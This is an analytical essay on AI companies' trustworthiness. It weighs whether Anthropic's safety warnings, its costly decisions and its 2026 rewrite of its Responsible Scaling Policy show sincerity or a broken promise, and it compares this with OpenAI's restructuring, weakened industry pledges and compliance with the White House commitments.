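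The defence may be correct, but it is poor evidence of motive. It supports staying in front whatever happens, which a company that cared only about money would also want to do. For the same reason, racing is poor evidence that Anthropic is insincere. Anthropic would give better evidence of its motives by naming in advance the circumstances in which it would slow down alone. Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

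Anthropic profits from its reputation for safety. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group, has called that reputation a "veneer" that the company used to market itself, according to the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. But a company that deserved such a reputation would profit from it too. On Hardin's account of trust, this arrangement is desirable, because a company that earns money from being careful has its own reason to stay careful. The profit becomes a problem only if customers and recruits can't tell when the company stops being careful.

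Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, and Amodei defends the change as necessary flexibility. The signatories' claim that Anthropic did this "quietly" is hard to accept, because Anthropic published the new policy and the organisers themselves told their readers about the dropped commitment in a March newsletter, the Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*.

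The complaint about lobbying rests partly on a draft bill that leaked in October 2026 and would have overridden some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had publicly advocated for months into legal language. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and finds it inadequate. Anthropic has a better answer in its support for SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. The company's chief executive points out in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025) that the law exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption. A company trying to burden start-ups with regulation would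 be unlikely to propose that. But the exemption doesn't address the suspicion that Anthropic wants rules that favor it over its large rivals.

Even if every premise is true, the premises alone don't establish the conclusion. The charges about branding, pledges and lobbying concern whether outsiders can take Anthropic's word, but they don't show that its systems are dangerous. The charges about warning and racing support the conclusion more directly, if one adds that no company is safe while it hurries to build something it believes could escape control. That argument doesn't depend on Anthropic's honesty. It also applies to any rival that does the same, and the statement describes the rivals as racing too. The signatories single out Anthropic because it presents itself as the safe one.

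Anthropic's general answer to such criticism hasn't changed much since its founding. A spokesperson told Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, that the company remains true to its vision and tries to show that developers can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, but an insincere company would have said much the same.

### Whether warnings of danger are marketing

Many people think AI companies warn about their products in order to sell them. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, gives the most careful version of this argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He argues that a technology that could wipe out civilisation sounds easily able to answer office email, so warnings advertise its power whether or not anyone intends them to. He accepts that the risks may be real.

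In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that AI companies did not invent concern about AI risk to serve their own interests. He cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe outcome. He also links to the record of a 2013 discussion in which Amodei debated the risks of superintelligence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, and Amodei did not work in technology.

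The survey suggests that the warnings are reasonable, but a cynical company could repeat reasonable warnings too. The 2013 record is better evidence of sincerity, because Amodei had no AI product to sell then and an insincere person would have had little reason to join the debate. But it only shows what he believed thirteen years ago, not how much that belief influences a company with more than 5,000 employees and public shareholders.

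A company's warning to investors that its products could be catastrophic is weak evidence of sincere concern, because a cynical company with good lawyers would include it too. Anthropic's prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But any company selling shares on Wall Street has to disclose potential risks to investors, as Ortutay (2026) explains in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Leaving out a danger that Anthropic's chief executive discusses in public would invite lawsuits if the danger materialised.

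The length of the warnings adds little evidence. Ortutay counted 93 pages of risk factors in Anthropic's 335-page filing and 38 in the filing of its rival SpaceX, which runs to more than 250 pages. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta. But the count was 50,400 for Quantinuum, a quantum computing company whose technology is not expected to cause a global catastrophe.

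The tone of the prospectus is more revealing. Mowshowitz found that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays the danger down "quite a lot", as if Anthropic wanted to sound like a normal company. If fear of extinction attracted investors, we would expect Anthropic to emphasise it in the document that investors read most closely. Mowshowitz's reading therefore counts against the marketing theory, but it also implies that Anthropic was less frank with investors than with the public.

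A company's warnings outside its prospectus are voluntary, so they can be more informative about its motives than the warnings inside it. In September 2026, with Anthropic expected to file for its share sale within days, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that three rival companies joined Anthropic in endorsing a possible pause and that world markets dipped the following Monday. A company that cared only about its share price had an obvious reason to wait until after the sale. Still, the sale went ahead in November and raised more than $81 billion, so any financial cost to Anthropic was bearable.

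The technology investor Gavin Baker, whom Olson quotes, said Amodei was surely sincere, but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Both claims can be true, though people often treat the second as a refutation of the first. Profit makes a proposal weaker evidence of sincerity, because it makes an insincere company more likely to propose it too. The proposal would be evidence of insincerity only if a sincere company were less likely than an insincere one to make it. But someone who really feared AI would probably call for a slowdown, including one that happened to protect his lead.

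In at least one case, a warning was an advertisement. During a World Cup quarter-final in July 2026, Anthropic ran a commercial that showed a burning house and then, after a voice asked who would hit the brakes, a cemetery. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, reports that Sam Altman took it for satire. The commercial presented Anthropic as the company that worries about the hard questions. This differs from the sales pitch Serazio describes because it sold the company's carefulness more than the technology's power. Anthropic plainly uses danger in its marketing, but this doesn't explain why Amodei was worried before he had anything to market.

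### Acts that cost something

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI listed nine reasons he doubted Anthropic, including $500 billion in computing deals, the loosened safety policy and the leaked bill. In his October post, Amodei answered with nine decisions that he said had cost the company money and improved safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, sets out both lists and sums up Amodei's case as one of costly signals.

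Lists like these are easy to make. Anthropic makes thousands of decisions a year, so it could produce nine that looked noble and nine that looked greedy whether or not it was sincere. A fairer test would choose the decisions before anyone knew how they turned out, for instance by including every major model release. The individual acts are still worth examining, and the most expensive may have been Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

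In July 2025 the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the defence department, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth $200 million. The department later wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused because this would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced a government-wide ban on Anthropic's products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August and called the government's actions retaliatory. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Nolan reports that the prospectus lists possible consequences, including customers delaying purchases or demanding extra contractual protection.

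The agreement was worth about $100 million a year, a small amount for a company whose annualised revenue Amodei put at $7 billion in October 2025. The government's reaction did Anthropic more harm, but that harm is evidence of the company's motives only to the extent that it expected the harm when it refused. By the autumn Anthropic knew what the harm was and was still fighting, which is better evidence than the original refusal.

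Anthropic's refusal can be read in several less flattering ways. Refusing to help with surveillance may please customers and, especially, researchers whom Anthropic would struggle to replace. A company might avoid autonomous weapons because it fears the blame if a weapon using its model shoots the wrong person. Anthropic's objection was also narrow, since by its own account Claude was already running on classified government networks. In March, Techdirt's *Anthropic’s Statement To The ‘Department Of War’ Reads Like A Hostage Note* (2026) criticised the statement's tone, although the site sided with the company in the dispute.

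The odds form shows how much these readings matter. If you think 80% of sincere companies would have refused the Pentagon, and only 20% of insincere ones, the ratio is 4, and even odds become an 80% probability of sincerity. Someone who thinks the refusal was good for recruitment might put the second figure at 60%, which lowers the ratio to 1.3 and the resulting probability to 57%. Both are reasoning correctly from different beliefs about what a cynical company would do. The 60% figure seems too high for most companies, because few would risk an open fight with the federal government to please their staff. But even the 20% figure supports only a limited conclusion. The refusal shows that Anthropic will make sacrifices to keep its models out of certain uses, but it is weak evidence of whether the company would make sacrifices to slow down its research.

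Holding back a model is closer to that question. Amodei said that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. In the meantime, only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use them. He wrote that "we likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A purely commercial company might also have waited, since a wave of break-ins using its product would have been expensive. Mowshowitz, who does not consider any of the nine decisions a scheme, thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to make several of them. Anthropic also kept using its best models internally while customers waited, so the delay hurt its sales more than its research.

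Outsiders should also ask who measured the cost. Amodei says Anthropic gave up "significant short-term revenue" by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, but he gives no figure. He made the claim in a statement meant to reassure the Trump administration, which had its own reasons to like the policy. Until someone can check the amount, the claim that the refusal was costly is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, because a company could say the same thing if it had lost very little.

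### What OpenAI's change of structure shows

OpenAI once gave a stronger signal of its motives when its founders set it up in 2015 as a non-profit, which limited their ability to get rich from it. In 2019 they added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. In late 2024 OpenAI proposed to free the for-profit arm from the non-profit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October it turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation without the cap. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the shares and the power to appoint the board.

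*Artificial Guarantees*, a collection of broken promises compiled by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts OpenAI's claim that non-profit status kept it accountable to humanity with Altman's talk of becoming a for-profit company. The contrast is real, but it does not prove that the original claim was a pretence. Training costs rose far beyond what donors would pay, so even a sincere company might have restructured, though an insincere one almost certainly would have. If the probabilities of restructuring were 60% for a sincere company and 95% for an insincere one, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.6, which is moderate evidence against sincerity. OpenAI's retreat from the plan in May 2025 adds almost nothing in its favour, because it came under pressure from officials who could have gone to court.

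The case also shows a weakness in the original signal. OpenAI gave up little by forgoing profits in 2015, when it had none, and doing so helped it recruit idealistic researchers. The company revised the commitment later, when keeping it would have meant giving up much more. Outsiders should discount a commitment that a company can cancel once it becomes a burden, even while the company is keeping it.

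Anthropic never promised to forgo profit in this way, so it had less to abandon. It has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its mission, but Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The trust would take over once enough founders had left, and he expects it to act more as a competent governance body than as a safety body. So for now, outsiders have to rely mostly on the founders' motives.

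### Sincere and dangerous

Dave Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) against entrusting him with so much power. He thinks Amodei's concern "clearly takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since Amodei was not worried enough to delay going public. A company can sincerely hold one motive and still act on a stronger one. Its sacrifices are useful evidence because they show roughly how much it will give up for safety. Anthropic has given up months of sales and some government business, but not its place at the frontier.

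Suppose, though, that Amodei's concern outweighs everything else. He has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Someone who trusts his honesty and judgement should be more alarmed about the industry than someone who thinks he is selling something. Amodei would answer that careful developers can lower that probability, which may be true, but his sincerity is not evidence that they can.

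Conviction can also make a company harder to stop. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, commented on the statement and warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". A believer may carry on with a dangerous project that a cynic would abandon once it stopped being profitable. But a cynic will also abandon expensive safeguards when nobody is looking, so which is worse depends on how closely the company is watched.

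Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". They can think so without doubting its good faith. Mowshowitz argues that if making powerful AI safe mainly takes competence and care, Anthropic's approach might succeed once it fixes some sloppy operations. If the problem is much harder than that, a careful company at the frontier could cause a catastrophe while trying its best to prevent one. Outsiders can't settle which is true from evidence about Amodei's motives. They would need to know how well the safety methods work.

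## When a changed safety policy is a broken promise

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause AI development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Critics call this a broken promise, and the MisAnthropic Statement took up that complaint in November. Defenders reply that the company updated a policy it had always said it might update. Which side is right depends on what Anthropic told people and what that entitled them to expect.

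### What different statements entitle people to expect

Suppose you have a flight on Friday and a friend owns a car. She could lead you to expect a lift in at least five ways.

| Kind of statement | What your friend says or does | What you may expect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Promise | "I'll drive you." | She drives you, even if she would rather do something else by Friday. |
| Conditional commitment | "I'll drive you if my car is back from the garage." | She drives you if the car is back, tells you honestly whether it is, and doesn't delay the repair to get out of it. |
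| Statement of intent | "I'm planning to drive to the airport on Friday." | She really has that plan. She may change it, but should tell you if she knows you are counting on her. |
| Forecast | "I'll probably be going that way on Friday." | She has made an honest and reasonably careful guess. |
| Impression left uncorrected | She hears you say that she is driving you, watches you cancel your taxi, and keeps quiet. | She corrects you while you can still book another taxi. |

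Employees and supporters often describe a company's plans more firmly than its documents do, and the company benefits. A company that keeps quiet about this has not lied, but it has let others suffer from a misunderstanding that it could have corrected with one sentence.

Companies also tend to reserve the right to revise their safety policies. A friend who says "I promise to drive you, but I may change my mind" has only told you her plans. But a company can reserve the right to revise its policy and still make a commitment. If it says it will follow the policy until it publishes a new one, people can expect it to follow the current text and announce any change. If it also says when it may revise the policy, they can expect it to revise it only then.

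A company's promise to the public is harder to get out of than a private promise because nobody can release the company from it, the way you can release a friend from her promise if her child falls ill. If the company comes to think the promise was a mistake, it can only give notice, explain itself and accept that some people will feel let down.

### How Anthropic's pause commitment changed

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. The third level, ASL-3, includes stronger protection against the theft of model weights and filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that if its ability to build models outran its ability to meet the required level, "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment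 of new models" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

The policy had an exception from the start, and Anthropic later widened it. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), written for the research organisation GovAI, compares the versions. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent. In October 2024, version 2 added a broader exception in a footnote. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the danger. It would still have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and work hard to persuade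 the US government to regulate.

Because of this clause, Williams and Freund regard every commitment in version 2 as conditional in principle. But Anthropic also called the policy "a public commitment" not to build or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. A reader who skipped the footnotes would have read that as a promise.

In version 3, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed that description and the commitment to pause. It had previously required itself to protect models at higher capability levels from government-backed hackers, but now recommended this protection for the whole industry instead. It kept the safeguards it already had.

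Anthropic (2026) blamed a combination of three circumstances in its announcement. First, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but slower laboratory studies had not shown that the risk was high. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the later safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had concluded that stopping the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

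Anthropic replaced the pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. The roadmap lists safety goals, which Anthropic presents as public targets, not "hard commitments". The Risk Reports, due every three to six months, assess the danger from its released models and from any models it uses only internally that add significant risk. Williams and Freund explain that outside experts must review a report only if it covers an extremely capable model and Anthropic has significantly redacted it. Anthropic also promised to try to match any rival's safeguards that work better than its own and cost about the same.

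Anthropic also removed a threshold it was close to reaching. Under version 2, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to publish a case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached that point, but admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later it dropped the threshold and kept only a higher one. Similarly, in May 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 into effect, it had narrowed the list of thieves that ASL-3 security was supposed to stop.

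Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it wasn't simply avoiding the work of writing one. But outsiders can't plan around a threshold that a company may change as it gets close to it. Anthropic's list of versions shows four revisions to version 3 of the policy since February, most recently in July. Some made the policy stricter. In April, for example, Anthropic allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers.

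### The case that Anthropic broke a promise

The accusation is easier to assess as an argument with four premises:

1. Anthropic invited outsiders to rely on it to pause if its safeguards fell behind.
2. Some outsiders did rely on it.
3. Anthropic withdrew the commitment in version 3.
4. Anthropic's right to revise the policy did not cancel the invitation.

If all four are true, Anthropic broke a promise, or something close enough to one that people may hold the company to account for it.

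The 2023 text supports the claim about an invitation, and Anthropic's employees made the invitation firmer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast, like Ulysses, who was tied up so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. He wrote this in comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), a defence of the new policy by the Anthropic employee who led its drafting.

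He also quotes an exchange from 2023. A critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, answered that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic must not have read it. Hubinger now says he meant only that the text was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. His words allow that reading, but the complaint was about what Anthropic would actually do, and anyone who saw him scold the critic would reasonably have concluded that the company meant to pause.

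Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks this exchange is a poor example but accepts the general point. In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, Thomas says that much of the first version, and many employees, presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments than he now thinks made sense. He includes himself among those who acted poorly. Because Thomas has reason to defend his employer, his admission is better evidence than a critic's memory of old conversations.

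The evidence that people relied on the pause is weaker. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who works on AI risk, says that Anthropic and its staff used the policy to recruit people who worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas agrees that it played some role in recruitment. Habryka says that some people he spoke to wanted America to race China partly because they assumed Anthropic would keep its models safe from Chinese hackers, as it had committed to do. But a commenter who had often discussed such security with funders and policy researchers could not remember anyone mentioning Anthropic's policy. People who took a job because of the pause have a stronger complaint than people who only approved of it, because they gave something up.

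Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company had made "any kind of U-turn" and said that it would not help anyone for Anthropic to stop training models while competitors raced ahead. In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. It had always been free to pause, but version 3 took away other people's grounds for expecting it to do so.

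Anthropic can fairly say that it never failed to pause when its policy required it, because it changed the policy first, in 2026. In October 2024 it admitted, among other shortfalls, that it had broken the policy by finishing a round of tests three days late, and hardly anyone minded. The 2026 change mattered far more, although it broke no such rule. A company's record of compliance with its own policy therefore leaves out the changes that outsiders care about most.

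Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change early instead of waiting until the old policy got in its way. Early notice reduces the harm of breaking a promise, but the promise is still broken. If a friend who promised you a lift on Friday cancels on Wednesday, you at least have time to book a taxi.

The hardest question is what Anthropic's right to revise the policy allowed it to do. Habryka says that a company that can change a commitment at any time has not committed to anything. He imagines assuring a worried LessWrong user that the site's privacy policy forbids sharing her private messages, then a week later using a clause that lets him change the policy and sending her messages to strangers. His assurance would have misled her even though the clause may permit what he did.

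Anthropic behaved better than the website owner in that story, since it gave notice before any model had triggered a pause. But the exception in version 2 does not cover what it did, because that exception applied when a rival went ahead without safeguards. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to cross the thresholds first. Anthropic therefore had to rely on its general power to amend the policy. Readers could reasonably have expected it to use that power to find better ways of keeping risks low, and the first version had set a higher bar for changes than Anthropic eventually applied.

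The strength of the complaint depends on who is making it. People who had only read the policy can say that Anthropic used its right to revise more freely than the text had led them to expect, while those who heard from employees that the company had bound itself to the policy can say that it broke a promise. Anthropic might answer that those employees had no authority to make promises. According to Habryka, however, they were senior people who had helped draft the policy, and a company that lets such people speak for it has to correct them if they are wrong.

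### Karnofsky's defence

Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023. He joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, after it had made its commitments, and started pushing for the rewrite a month later. He concedes that the old policy made it easy to think the company had bound itself, and writes that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

Karnofsky thinks people should have expected revisions. He saw Anthropic's 2023 policy as a first attempt, meant to make companies build safeguards faster and to give governments something to copy. He never expected a company to pause for long on its own. METR's original proposal allowed a cautious developer to keep going if others were racing ahead and the developer had exhausted the alternatives. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Habryka agrees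 that Karnofsky has been consistent in his view of the policy. But other people at Anthropic may have given outsiders a different impression. Habryka says none of them told him the policy depended on rivals adopting similar ones.

Karnofsky's most persuasive argument is that the old policy gave people at Anthropic a reason to avoid finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Such a finding could have forced the company to stop for years, because it saw no quick way to protect its models from state hackers. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models were still below the thresholds. People with epilepsy have a similar reason to hide a seizure if they could lose their driving licence by reporting it. Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements, but he expects honest reports to be easier to write when no conclusion would force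 the company to stop.

This is a good reason to change the policy, but not necessarily to remove the penalty for an alarming finding, as Anthropic did. Anthropic could have kept the penalty and let someone else decide whether a model had crossed the line. Karnofsky replies that outside review is still experimental, and that an unreasonable reviewer could do a lot of damage because Anthropic could not rebut the review without revealing secrets. He may be right, but then outsiders have to accept the company's own assessment and also lose the pause. His account also gives them a reason to doubt the assessments Anthropic made under the old policy, even if the people who wrote them were honest.

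Karnofsky also argues that companies rarely know enough to choose good commitments years in advance. To meet ASL-3, Anthropic concentrated on preventing the theft of large model weight files, and he worries that it neglected duller measures that would have improved its security more generally. Anthropic also failed to find a clear line at which a model becomes dangerous. It activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low. Nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks that pausing on such evidence would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals recruit staff and raise money. He prefers ambitious but achievable goals, and says he runs five kilometres faster when he is chasing his personal record than he would if he were chasing the world record.

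All of this shows that Anthropic should not have made the promise, not that it never made one. Habryka says he told employees at the time that no company could secure its models against governments without drastic changes, and that they dismissed him as lacking expertise. If so, the problem was foreseeable, and Anthropic's lapse was partly one of competence, because it did not know what it could deliver. It also failed Hawley's test that our commitments should not outstrip our actions.

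Habryka and Mowshowitz both hold Anthropic accountable for making a promise and breaking it, though neither wants it to go back to the old policy. Mowshowitz writes, "Your defense that the move was correct does not excuse you from its consequences," but he also says that essentially nobody wants the company to pause merely because it said it would. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks abandoning it was right. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling and campaign for a general pause, but thinks that stopping *because of the policy* would look like self-sabotage.

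A developer can be right to change a safety policy and still break a promise by changing it. A surgeon who misses her daughter's recital to operate on a car crash victim has done the right thing, but she still owes her daughter an apology, and she should stop promising to attend recitals when she is on call.

Karnofsky wants people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a company does wrong when it loosens a commitment. But that would remove most of a commitment's value. If a company may drop a promise whenever this seems best, and critics may object only when dropping it was a mistake, they learn nothing from the promise beyond the company's current opinion. Mowshowitz describes the prospect of public anger as "exactly the enforcement mechanism" that gave the old policy its force. Karnofsky does want some friction, and says this revision took a long and effortful process.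 But internal friction protects outsiders only from careless changes, not from changes the company's leaders have carefully considered and want.

Mowshowitz asks Anthropic to say from now on that it "intends" to do things instead of saying it is "committed" to them. Thomas suggested "committed to under this policy" as a compromise, but Mowshowitz rejected it. Thomas's phrase seems fair if readers understand how easily the company can replace the policy.

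### The belief that Anthropic would not push the frontier

Some of the anger at version 3 goes back to an earlier disappointment. In Anthropic's first years, many people who worried about AI believed that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities, which they took to mean that it would study powerful models without being the first to make AI more powerful. By early 2026, its Claude models were among the most capable in the world.

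Ruben Bloom, another member of the LessWrong community, says Anthropic employees told him in 2022 that he should worry less because the company "commits to not push the frontier". Mowshowitz believed this too. He says Anthropic knew people were making major life decisions on this basis, and that when it did push the frontier, people were told it had never promised not to. Habryka admits that the evidence is mostly private, which makes it hard for outsiders to assess. The philosopher Robert Long says Anthropic's official position did not strictly imply such a commitment, but that the company "gave off and benefited from" the belief that it had made one.

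The most innocent explanation is that employees described a hope and their listeners repeated it to others as a promise. Mowshowitz acknowledges that many people heard it second-hand, which would explain why they remember different wordings. But Bloom heard it from employees directly, so second-hand retelling does not explain his account.

Anthropic may also have changed its plans. If its leaders intended to hold back in 2022 and later changed their minds because of competition, employees described that intention accurately at the time. The company's fault would then be failing to tell the people relying on that intention that it had changed. By 2023 Anthropic was arguing publicly that researchers need the most capable models to study the worst dangers. This should have led anyone who believed it would hold back to reconsider, although a company can work with such models without being the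 first to build them.

A less flattering possibility is that leaders knew about the belief and didn't correct it because it was useful. Thomas says that talk of not pushing the frontier mattered significantly more for recruitment than the RSP did, so Anthropic had a motive to keep quiet. Mowshowitz sees no sign that anyone corrected the record. The worst explanation is that leaders planned all along to push the frontier and encouraged staff to say otherwise. Showing this would require evidence of what the leaders planned in 2022, but the testimony is about what employees said.

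The testimony best fits the explanation that Anthropic changed its plans, kept quiet when it was convenient, or both. That would still be a lapse in integrity, though a smaller one than deceit. It also makes Anthropic's conduct over the RSP harder to excuse. According to Bloom, the RSP became the new reason to trust the company after the belief about the frontier proved wrong. By then, Anthropic should have known how readily its supporters took its intentions as promises.

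### Four companies with weaker pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause if their models approach dangerous thresholds. OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind has in effect cancelled pause commitments from earlier versions of its framework.

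The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using published documents, news reports and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first overall with a C+. It also got the highest grade for its safety framework, a B-, even though one reviewer thought its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

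The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. A panel less worried about AI risk might have given higher grades. But the finding about pledges depends much less on the panel's opinions, because anyone can compare the old and new frameworks.

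If the reviewer meant that other companies copied Anthropic's retreat, the dates only partly support this. OpenAI's current framework dates from April 2025, ten months before version 3, so OpenAI could have copied only the looser exception Anthropic had adopted in October 2024. Google DeepMind and Meta published their latest versions in April 2026. They may have followed Anthropic or responded to the same competition.

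Four companies with very different leaders loosened similar pledges, so competition probably explains the changes better than any one leader's character does. That makes Anthropic's change weaker evidence that its leaders are unusually dishonest, but it also suggests that more honest leaders would not have kept the pledge to pause.

### Whether to believe the next commitment

Some people no longer believe any of AI companies' commitments. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for over two decades, says that as far as he can recall, companies that promise to do something expensive for safety later always renege "as soon as the bill comes due", though he gives no count. His one exception is Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google with an ethics board.

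His rule concerns expensive promises about the future, and much of what Anthropic promised in version 3 is neither very expensive nor far off. Anthropic has kept several of these promises. By April 2026 it had launched the ambitious security research projects on its roadmap, and in August it published a *Risk Report*. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its own safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met these goals, but they are specific enough that missing them would have been embarrassing.

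A company can keep promises like these without falling behind its rivals, so Anthropic's record on them is good evidence that it will publish its next report but weak evidence that it would ever stop training a model. Outsiders should trust its new commitments less the more it would lose by keeping them. If Anthropic promised to give up its lead or a year's revenue, they would need to know what would hold it to that promise besides its leaders' judgement at the time. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding commitments that would still constrain the company, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability.

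Mowshowitz has more hope for stands a company takes now than for stands it says it will take later, and he gives Anthropic credit for its dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic has since taken another stand. On 30 November 2026, Amodei wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause is narrower than the 2023 commitment, which covered training as well as release. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost to itself. By 5 December, the pause was five days old, too recent to show whether it would meet either condition.

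## What companies have disclosed and withheld

A company's safety policies describe what it intends to do. Outsiders also need to know what it has already done, which they often learn only if the company volunteers it. Candour means telling people what they need to know to judge you, including facts that count against you. It requires more than honesty, because someone can say nothing false and still leave out what matters most.

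Critics have accused AI companies of making false statements, making misleading ones, disclosing information late, withholding it, and using agreements to silence others. Someone selling a house with a cellar that floods could do any of these. She could say that it has never flooded, say truthfully that it stayed dry all summer when there was a drought, mention the floods only after the buyer has signed the contract, never mention them, or pay the previous tenant to keep quiet. Silencing the tenant also deprives the buyer of someone who could have contradicted her. These accusations need different evidence. Proving a lie requires showing that the speaker knew the truth, while proving a late disclosure requires only the relevant dates.

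### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including to test models for dangerous abilities, protect model weights and report what their models can do. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The White House set up no way to check whether they complied. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched for evidence of compliance in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024.

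The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting employees who might steal its models. A company got a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

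Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. Random scoring would have produced agreement about half the time, so small differences between companies' scores mean little. Some scores are also inflated. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and sound, partly because half of them made no models that generate either and mostly got the points automatically.

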